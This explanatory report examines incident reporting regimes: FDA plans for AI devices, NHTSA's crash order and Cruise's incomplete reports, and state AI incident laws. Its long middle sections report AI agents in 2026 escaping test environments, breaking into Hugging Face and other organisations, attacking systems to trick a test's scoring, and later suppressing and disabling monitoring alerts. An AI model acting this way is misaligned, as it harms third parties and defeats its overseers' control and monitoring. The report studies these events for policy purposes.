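For the mammography tool, a plan might let the company retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the result without asking the FDA again, provided it finds at least 90% of cancers in a fresh set of scans and performs no worse than before for any group of patients. The plan wouldn't cover a version that failed this test. The plan thus contains a prediction, a limit fixed in advance and a way to test later versions against that limit, whereas Amsterdam published no such limit for Smart Check.

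The plans only partly connect assessment to monitoring. They are optional, and they cover changes the manufacturer makes to the model, whereas the decline in the example came from a change in the hospitals. A company that never retrains its model doesn't need a plan, even if the model's performance declines badly. The guidance encourages manufacturers to monitor performance in use, but they still need hospitals to give them outcome data. A new version could also pass a plan's tests on a carefully chosen set of scans and then do worse on ordinary patients.

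In 2026 the FDA began to replace MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System. According to the FDA, the new system combines reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products, and uses AI to redact and digitise them. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that devices were due to join by the end of May and that data would be available in near real time. This could shorten the monthly wait before a report becomes public. The system will still lack the reports that hospitals never file. The consolidation also removes some report codes, and it does not by itself require anyone to measure accuracy.

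The FDA also plans to loosen a restriction on using *real-world evidence*, meaning data from ordinary care, in device reviews. Simon, Paasche-Orlow and Noorchashm (2026) object in *How Much Evidence is Enough?* that this signals a looser standard for devices while the agency demands stronger evidence for vaccines. For AI, the change could be useful if it gives manufacturers a reason to collect outcomes from many hospitals, which are needed to detect a gradual decline in performance. It would be harmful if companies used weak data to avoid trials, because the FDA would then depend even more on reports after sale to find faults that the trials would have caught.

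## Automated vehicles: the US crash reporting order and the Cruise case

Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. This was an early mandatory reporting scheme for systems that rely on AI. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise filed two reports under it that left out the most important fact about a crash.

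### Who must report, and when

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act already let NHTSA order any person to file reports, so the agency didn't need a new law to send a "standing general order" to a list of companies. The first list had 108 names, including carmakers, ride-hailing companies and AI developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Companies that aren't on the list have no duty to report.

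The order covers two kinds of technology. *Automated driving systems* do all the driving, at least under some conditions. *Level 2* driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended and the crash had one of the results in the table. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't avoid a report by having the system hand back control just before impact. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to a crash between others. The company must report a qualifying crash it hears about from any source, including the news, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

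NHTSA has changed its crash reporting deadlines twice. *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (Hogan Lovells, 2021) describes the original deadlines, and *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the first change.

| Result of the crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
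| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days, for automated driving systems only |
| Lesser damage, for automated driving systems only | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with an exemption for some minor damage |

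NHTSA (2021) explained that the one-day report was meant to alert the agency to crashes that might need immediate follow-up, while the ten-day report gave the company time to gather details. The 2025 amendment replaced both with one report within five days. Companies now send an update only if they learn something materially new. They also no longer have to report damage of $1,000 or less if another vehicle hit the automated car.

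NHTSA aimed to reduce the burden on companies without losing safety information. Dropping the requirement to report dents probably achieves that. The longer deadline is harder to defend, because every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, and a fault that injures one person can injure another before the company has to report the first crash.

NHTSA publishes the reports each month, after removing personal details and the exact date. Each report includes the company's name, the model of car and a narrative of what happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists three things that a company may ask to keep confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative matters most to outsiders, since it may be the only part that explains the crash. A company that reports late or untruthfully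 risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order also doesn't require a report when a car causes harm without a collision, such as by delaying an ambulance, even if the patient dies. In July 2026, NHTSA complained that driverless cars were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*).

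### Crashes per mile

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so the published crash counts can't be converted into crash rates. The AI incident archives have the same problem. Mileage data would help, but it wouldn't make companies comparable.

Suppose one company runs robotaxis in cities and learns of every crash from the cars' own data. Another sells cars with Level 2 assistance, which people use mostly on motorways. Many of its cars can't send crash data, so it hears of only one crash in three. The table compares crashes in which an air bag deployed, which both companies must report. All the figures are illustrative.

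| | Robotaxi company | Carmaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported crashes | 20 | 40 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 20 million | 100 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Human drivers on the same roads, per million miles | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Actual rate compared with human drivers | 0.6 times | 3 times |

Judged only by crash counts and mileage, the carmaker's system looks more than twice as safe as the robotaxis. If we correct for crashes the carmaker never learned about, its system looks slightly worse than the robotaxis. It is far worse than human drivers on the same kind of road. NHTSA itself warns that a company with good data from its cars may report more crashes simply because it detects more.

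Rates based on a few events are also very uncertain. Cruise described the October 2023 crash as the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles. One event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. American drivers injure a pedestrian roughly once every 50 million miles, which falls within that range. It was therefore impossible to tell from Cruise's figure whether its cars were safer for pedestrians than human drivers, even before allowing for city streets having more pedestrians than motorways.

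Two bills in Congress would require companies to report mileage. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would replace the order with a national database of serious crashes. Manufacturers would report miles driven every quarter for at least five years, and states could not demand crash reports that the database already covers. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft required less extensive crash reporting. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act* page describes the other bill, which would write the existing reporting requirements into law and add mileage, unplanned stops and the blocking of emergency vehicles. This bill would fill more of the gaps, but researchers would also need mileage for each type of road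 to make a fair comparison.

The 2025 order is due to run until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how automated cars behave on the road.

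### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

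Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and on interviews with 88 people. The firm didn't interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report also doesn't cover GM's internal discussions, although GM was a client too.

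Cruise contractors reached the scene within about 15 minutes, and one photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Executives were concentrating on news coverage because early stories blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. At 10:04 p.m. staff produced a 21-second video for journalists that ended at about the moment the Cruise car hit the woman. The car's full 45-second recording was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise received a notification until 6:28.

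At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. It came up at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 and decided not to correct the company's public statement. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

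### What Cruise told each authority

According to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team still planned to play the full video without pointing out the dragging, and to wait for questions.

| Authority | Briefing on 3 October | What it heard or saw of the dragging | Received the full video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
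| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m., video call | The video kept stalling, and nobody mentioned the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars | 11:30 a.m., in person and by video | Most of the Cruise staff present said they played the full video, with glitches; the DMV said the video ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride services | About 12:30 p.m., telephone | Nothing; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video | 19 October |
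| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | 3:30 p.m., video call | The video played properly, officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes | Watched it during the call |

During the NHTSA call, the presenter paused the video after the first impact to answer questions and, according to at least two participants, never restarted it. Participants also remember him saying, or agreeing, that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody told NHTSA that the car had already moved with the pedestrian under it.

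Omissions in the written reports are harder to blame on a bad connection. NHTSA's order required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed its one-day report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, more than ten hours after the engineer's message, and left out the dragging. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging wrote the draft and sent it for approval to the lawyer whose "biggest issue" comment appears in the notes.

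For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal then reported to NHTSA that there were "no updates", and no lawyer appears to have checked it. On 19 October Cruise told the CPUC in writing that the car had pulled out of its lane, but not that it had dragged the woman. The third report to NHTSA, on 3 November, was the first to describe the car "pulling the individual forward". Cruise added those words after GM pressed for a fuller account.

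### How the omission came to light

NHTSA discovered the dragging by watching the recording Cruise had sent. Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter about it. The reporter asked Cruise for comment on 5 October, and Cruise decided not to respond. Forbes published what appears to be the first public report the next day. The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another government agency.

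On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two that Cruise had reported and two that had appeared only on social media. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were a danger to the public and that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software.

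Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, which makes little sense if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging. But one employee recalled hearing that a colleague who attended the DMV briefing had said afterwards, "we dodged a bullet". Sharing the video also does little to excuse the written reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that lets it avoid prosecution if it meets the terms.

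NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for the incomplete reports. The CPUC's penalty was $112,500, after Cruise offered $75,000. The three penalties together came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM. Losing the permits did far more damage. According to Fortune (2024), GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason. But by then Cruise had gone more than a year without driverless service.

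### What exposed the false account

Cruise had made the decisive recording, but it couldn't control everyone who had seen the scene or the video. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, and bystanders had posted footage showing where the car finally stopped. NHTSA had a copy of the recording within 17 hours, and city officials had watched it several times. Once officials talked to one another, they were bound to find out that an account without the dragging was incomplete.

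The reporting order contributed less because it doesn't require companies to attach their recordings. NHTSA could check the narrative only because it had separately asked for the video. An obvious improvement would be to require the raw recording with every report of a serious injury and to share it immediately with state authorities.

The 2025 amendment removed one opportunity for companies to correct an incomplete report. Cruise had to send NHTSA a further report in November 2023 even if it had nothing new to add, and GM used that occasion to insist that Cruise include the missing facts. Companies now have to update a report only if they learn something materially new. The dragging would not have counted, because Cruise had known about it since the first morning.

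Luu, a software engineer who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If he is right, regulators should expect similar omissions from AI developers, whose failures often happen on their own servers, where there are no bystanders and nobody else has the logs.

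## The AI agent breaches of July 2026 and how they became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done, just as Cruise had the recording of its crash. But Hugging Face had its own logs, and it disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. Over the next ten weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed similar events during tests, and OpenAI disclosed several more. State or EU law may have required them to tell officials certain things, but they mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public and when.

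### The victim's notice

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it three days later. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The company could tell from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

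OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. On 17 July, according to its later technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the breach. The companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it a week after the attack ended.

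OpenAI's own monitoring raised the 19 July alert, so OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had never published anything. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would also have told the public.

### OpenAI's first statement

OpenAI published its account the next day, 21 July, before finishing its investigation. OpenAI (2026) wrote that during an internal test with reduced safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to publish more.

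The headline presented the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both called for a fuller account, and that Schulman wanted a detailed transcript. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies described the start of the break-in differently.

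| What outsiders could not tell from the first statements | When an answer came |
| --- | --- |
| When the intrusion began and ended | Late July, from Hugging Face |
| Whose software the models had exploited to reach the internet | 28 July |
| Whether the models had broken in anywhere else | 28 July, in part: four accounts on four services, which OpenAI did not name |
| When OpenAI realised that its models were responsible | 5 August, in a conference talk |
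| How the models had worked together | 5 and 26 August |
| Why OpenAI had not noticed sooner | 26 August, in part |
| What exact instructions OpenAI had given the models | Not in OpenAI's report of 26 August |
| Whether OpenAI had told federal authorities | No answer in July: the FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI did not reply to Combs |

OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the software's name, because the maker was still fixing the flaw. It's harder to see a security reason for leaving out the dates, which other companies could have used to search their own logs for the same intruder.

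Hugging Face supplied the dates in a 23-page technical timeline. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates it to 27 July, and Willison (2026) linked to it the next day in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI contributed to the timeline but added only seven bullet points to its own statement, a contrast Forlini highlights.

Early accounts can also mislead people about who else was a victim. After the cloud company Modal Labs said that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems, Hugging Face updated its post to explain that Modal's infrastructure was sound. The agent had used an application that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured.

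### Other developers check their records

OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The incidents came from six runs, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious one, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live company data.

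Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated to April, so at least one victim had gone about three months without a warning. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. Anthropic did not name any of the three. It promised to release one lightly edited transcript within a week but withheld the others to protect the victims.

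Anthropic had begun its review because of OpenAI's statement, and that review probably led the security company Irregular to find further breaches. Anthropic's incidents had happened in tests involving Irregular, which later tested Astra, and Anthropic told Irregular about them on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website from a faulty test environment. OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August, adding that Irregular had also contacted other developers about related incidents.

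Meta's breach also occurred in a test with Irregular, but Mann reported it before Meta did. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter, who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

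On 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking for details it had left out: when it had notified the victim, which federal agencies it had told, whether any of its models had gained unauthorised access before and, if so, why it had not disclosed this. She gave Meta until 7 September to answer. A reporting rule would normally settle most of these questions in advance.

AISI discovered its incident independently when its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. An Anthropic model took 17 of the actions and an OpenAI model took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped. It found no harm resulting from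 the actions.

AISI briefed the authorities, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it detected the problem, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to warn the users whom the agents had contacted. On 4 August it published its first public notice and a 35-page technical report. This was the most complete of the early disclosures, but AISI had an easier job than the companies because it had only 122 runs to examine and no product to sell. Even so, it did not tell OpenAI about the two actions by OpenAI's model until 3 August, six days after the alert.

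### OpenAI's full account

OpenAI revealed more at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, including how it had discovered its own role. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles the dates from a video of the talk. OpenAI's 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended. That is fairly quick for a full report, given that aviation investigators aim for 12 months.

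OpenAI's most important new disclosure, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was that an internal team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. In early July, the company handled a separate security incident involving the same agents' activity and then resumed its hacking tests. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier activity was. The nuclear industry would call the May event a precursor. As with Davis-Besse, the people who could have acted on the warning had not understood it, although others inside the organisation had noticed it.

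On the same day, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had given them. They found that the agents could already produce the test answers and had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that its models broke in for the answers.

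This is a good argument for outside review, but METR and Redwood did not have the freedom of an aviation investigator. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their assignment therefore didn't cover the warning in May or why OpenAI took a week to notice the breach. OpenAI is itself reviewing how it handles such warnings.

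### More episodes in September

In late September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a national health database. *入侵美澳政府网站！OpenAI暂停最先进模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the breach happened in June and that OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell Australia until early September.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed several more episodes. Its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and agents gathering information from US government websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The commission said the agents had not accessed any nonpublic information. Transluce, a group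 that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

The most recent episode had happened five days earlier, on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to be offline sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. The episode caused little or no damage, but it showed that OpenAI's containment could still fail two months after the Hugging Face breach.

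### Tens of thousands of incidents under review

The next day, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Her sources expected the total to grow and said that many of the cases had not become public.

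Most of these cases are not known to have caused real-world harm. They include both failed and successful attempts, and some come from tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but researchers had made the task impossible to complete without escaping. Under the OECD's definitions, most of the cases would probably count as hazards, or as neither hazards nor incidents.

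Like the totals in the incident archives, the Axios figure is a count and not a rate, so it can't show whether models are becoming more dangerous. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small share of troubling ones can amount to tens of thousands of cases. The count also depends on the definition used. Anthropic's July review counted only actual break-ins and found three. The Axios figure does show how much companies have to review before they can tell victims or the public anything. US nuclear regulators had a similar problem with event reports before Three Mile Island.

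### OpenAI's pause

Hours after its disclosures of 25 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Condon counts this as its second pause in three months, after one in July that followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the review of past incidents had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

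A pause sets back a company racing its competitors, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement alone. But OpenAI decided what the pause covered and what would end it. Boeing, by contrast, could not declare the 737 MAX safe again after the FAA grounded it. The pause also didn't cover all of OpenAI's work. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), from Le Recul, a French site that tests AI products, reports that OpenAI released another model four days later.

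### How well voluntary disclosure worked

The disclosures gave other developers a lot of useful information. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing mistakes, and without the disclosures the victims of Anthropic's models might never have learned of the break-ins. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. That motive may have made the companies more willing to talk, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic reported that one of its models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real.

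The dates also show where the time went:

| Incident | When it happened | When the discloser learned | When the victim heard | When the public heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one not yet reached | 30 July |
| AISI, GitHub users and others | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
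| OpenAI, website in Irregular's test | Not stated | 29 July | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta, unnamed company | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Early August, after a press report |
| OpenAI, Australian database | June | August | Early September | Late September |
| OpenAI, public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | Not stated | 25 September |

In five of the seven cases, the public heard within a week of the discloser learning what had happened. The longest delays came before the companies knew. A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened those delays, because it starts only when a company learns of an event. Anthropic could have found its April breach much sooner by checking its test records regularly.

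In the Australian case, a deadline for notifying victims could have helped, because OpenAI knew about the breach for at least several days, and possibly a month, before it told the government whose system its agent had entered. OpenAI has argued that when its agents find a flaw in another company's system, that company should decide whether to publish it. That is a fair reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay telling the victim.

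The seven cases include only incidents that somebody made public, so they may also make the companies look faster than they are. Only the companies know which of the tens of thousands of incidents still under review have victims, and how long they have known about them.

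## Incident laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers by law to report *critical safety incidents* to the state. California's law, SB 53, had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, because nobody was injured and the one kind of incident that needs no injury or damage has a definition that is hard to meet.

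### What California requires

The text of the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | What happens | Harm required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
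| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk", as SB 53 defines it, becomes real | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

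This leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign government stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to an injury. A developer would also not have to report an escaped model that destroyed $900 million worth of property without hurting anyone, unless the model had deceived the developer.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a model that was about to hurt people would trigger it only if it met the deception definition.

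The report has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The law doesn't require the cause, the safety consequences or the corrective action, all of which a nuclear plant must cover in its written report. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. In the Cruise case, the dragging finally went on record in a compulsory follow-up report.

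Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to an online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The law doesn't mention sharing them with other developers or the victims, who may need a warning most urgently.

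From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to remove most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large ones. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would not face this fine for failing to report.

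SB 53 also protects employees who go to the authorities themselves, if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For these employees, the law defines such incidents slightly more broadly, so compromised weights count even if they lead only to property damage. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

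That protection is real, but employees must make a difficult judgement to qualify for it. The OpenAI team that saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in May 2026 would have needed reasonable cause to think that the event pointed to a possible catastrophe or that the company had broken the law. By contrast, a pilot can report a confusing clearance to NASA without estimating how many deaths it might cause.

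### New York and Illinois

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does. Developers can therefore decide once whether an event counts, but the definition's gaps are also the same in all three states.

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. It also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied to the July breach under any reading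 of the definition.

Some state laws also limit what officials may do with developers' assessments of the models they use internally. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since the federal government is often better placed to act on such information. They write that the information is much less useful if it stays within a state agency in Illinois.

### The Hugging Face breach under the definition

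The kinds of incident that require harm are easy to rule out. The breach caused no known injuries, and nothing suggests losses close to $1 billion. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but under SB 53 loss of control counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena divide the definition into three conditions and find each of them uncertain.

| Condition | For | Against |
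| --- | --- | --- |
| The models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring | They bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information | They may simply have used every means available, and nobody outside knew in July whether they had tried to hide it |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment, and OpenAI apparently didn't plan for an attack on a real company | It was still a test of hacking, with the usual safeguards switched off |
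| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The models carried out a cyberattack that no human had ordered | Nobody was hurt, the losses were limited, and most improvements in capability raise the risk somewhat |

The case for deception became stronger after their article appeared. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents were mainly looking for a way to trick OpenAI's scoring system, which is closer to deceiving the developer than stealing answers is. A lawyer for OpenAI could still reply that a scoring system measures performance and is not a control or a form of monitoring.

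The test exemption covers the breach if "this behavior" means hacking, which OpenAI's test was designed to elicit, but not if it means deceiving OpenAI, which the test wasn't designed to elicit. The second reading fits the sentence better, because the sentence describes deception. The exemption is sensible because it avoids requiring a separate incident report for every run of a test like the one OpenAI later built to tempt models into attacking a forbidden target.

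Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, a view Arnold and Llerena share. SB 53 defines it by a kind of conduct and a scale of harm. The breach matches the conduct almost word for word, since the definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The scale is harder to establish, because somebody would have to show that the breach materially increased the likelihood of an event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify what to compare the risk with, or how large an increase is material.

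All of the conditions must hold at once, so doubts about each one add up quickly. Suppose that a company's lawyer puts the chance that a court would find deception at 60%, the chance that the test exemption would not apply at 80%, and the chance that a court would find increased catastrophic risk at 30%. If these judgements are independent,

*chance that the event is reportable = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144*

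or about one in seven. The figures are only illustrative, but a company with this advice could decide in good faith not to file, even though two of the three conditions were probably met.

A later episode fits the wording better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's lawsuit against the company, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than stealing test answers is, but someone would still have to show that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had increased.

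California agreed that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is an official reading of the statute, not a court ruling, but a developer facing a similar event would probably rely on it.

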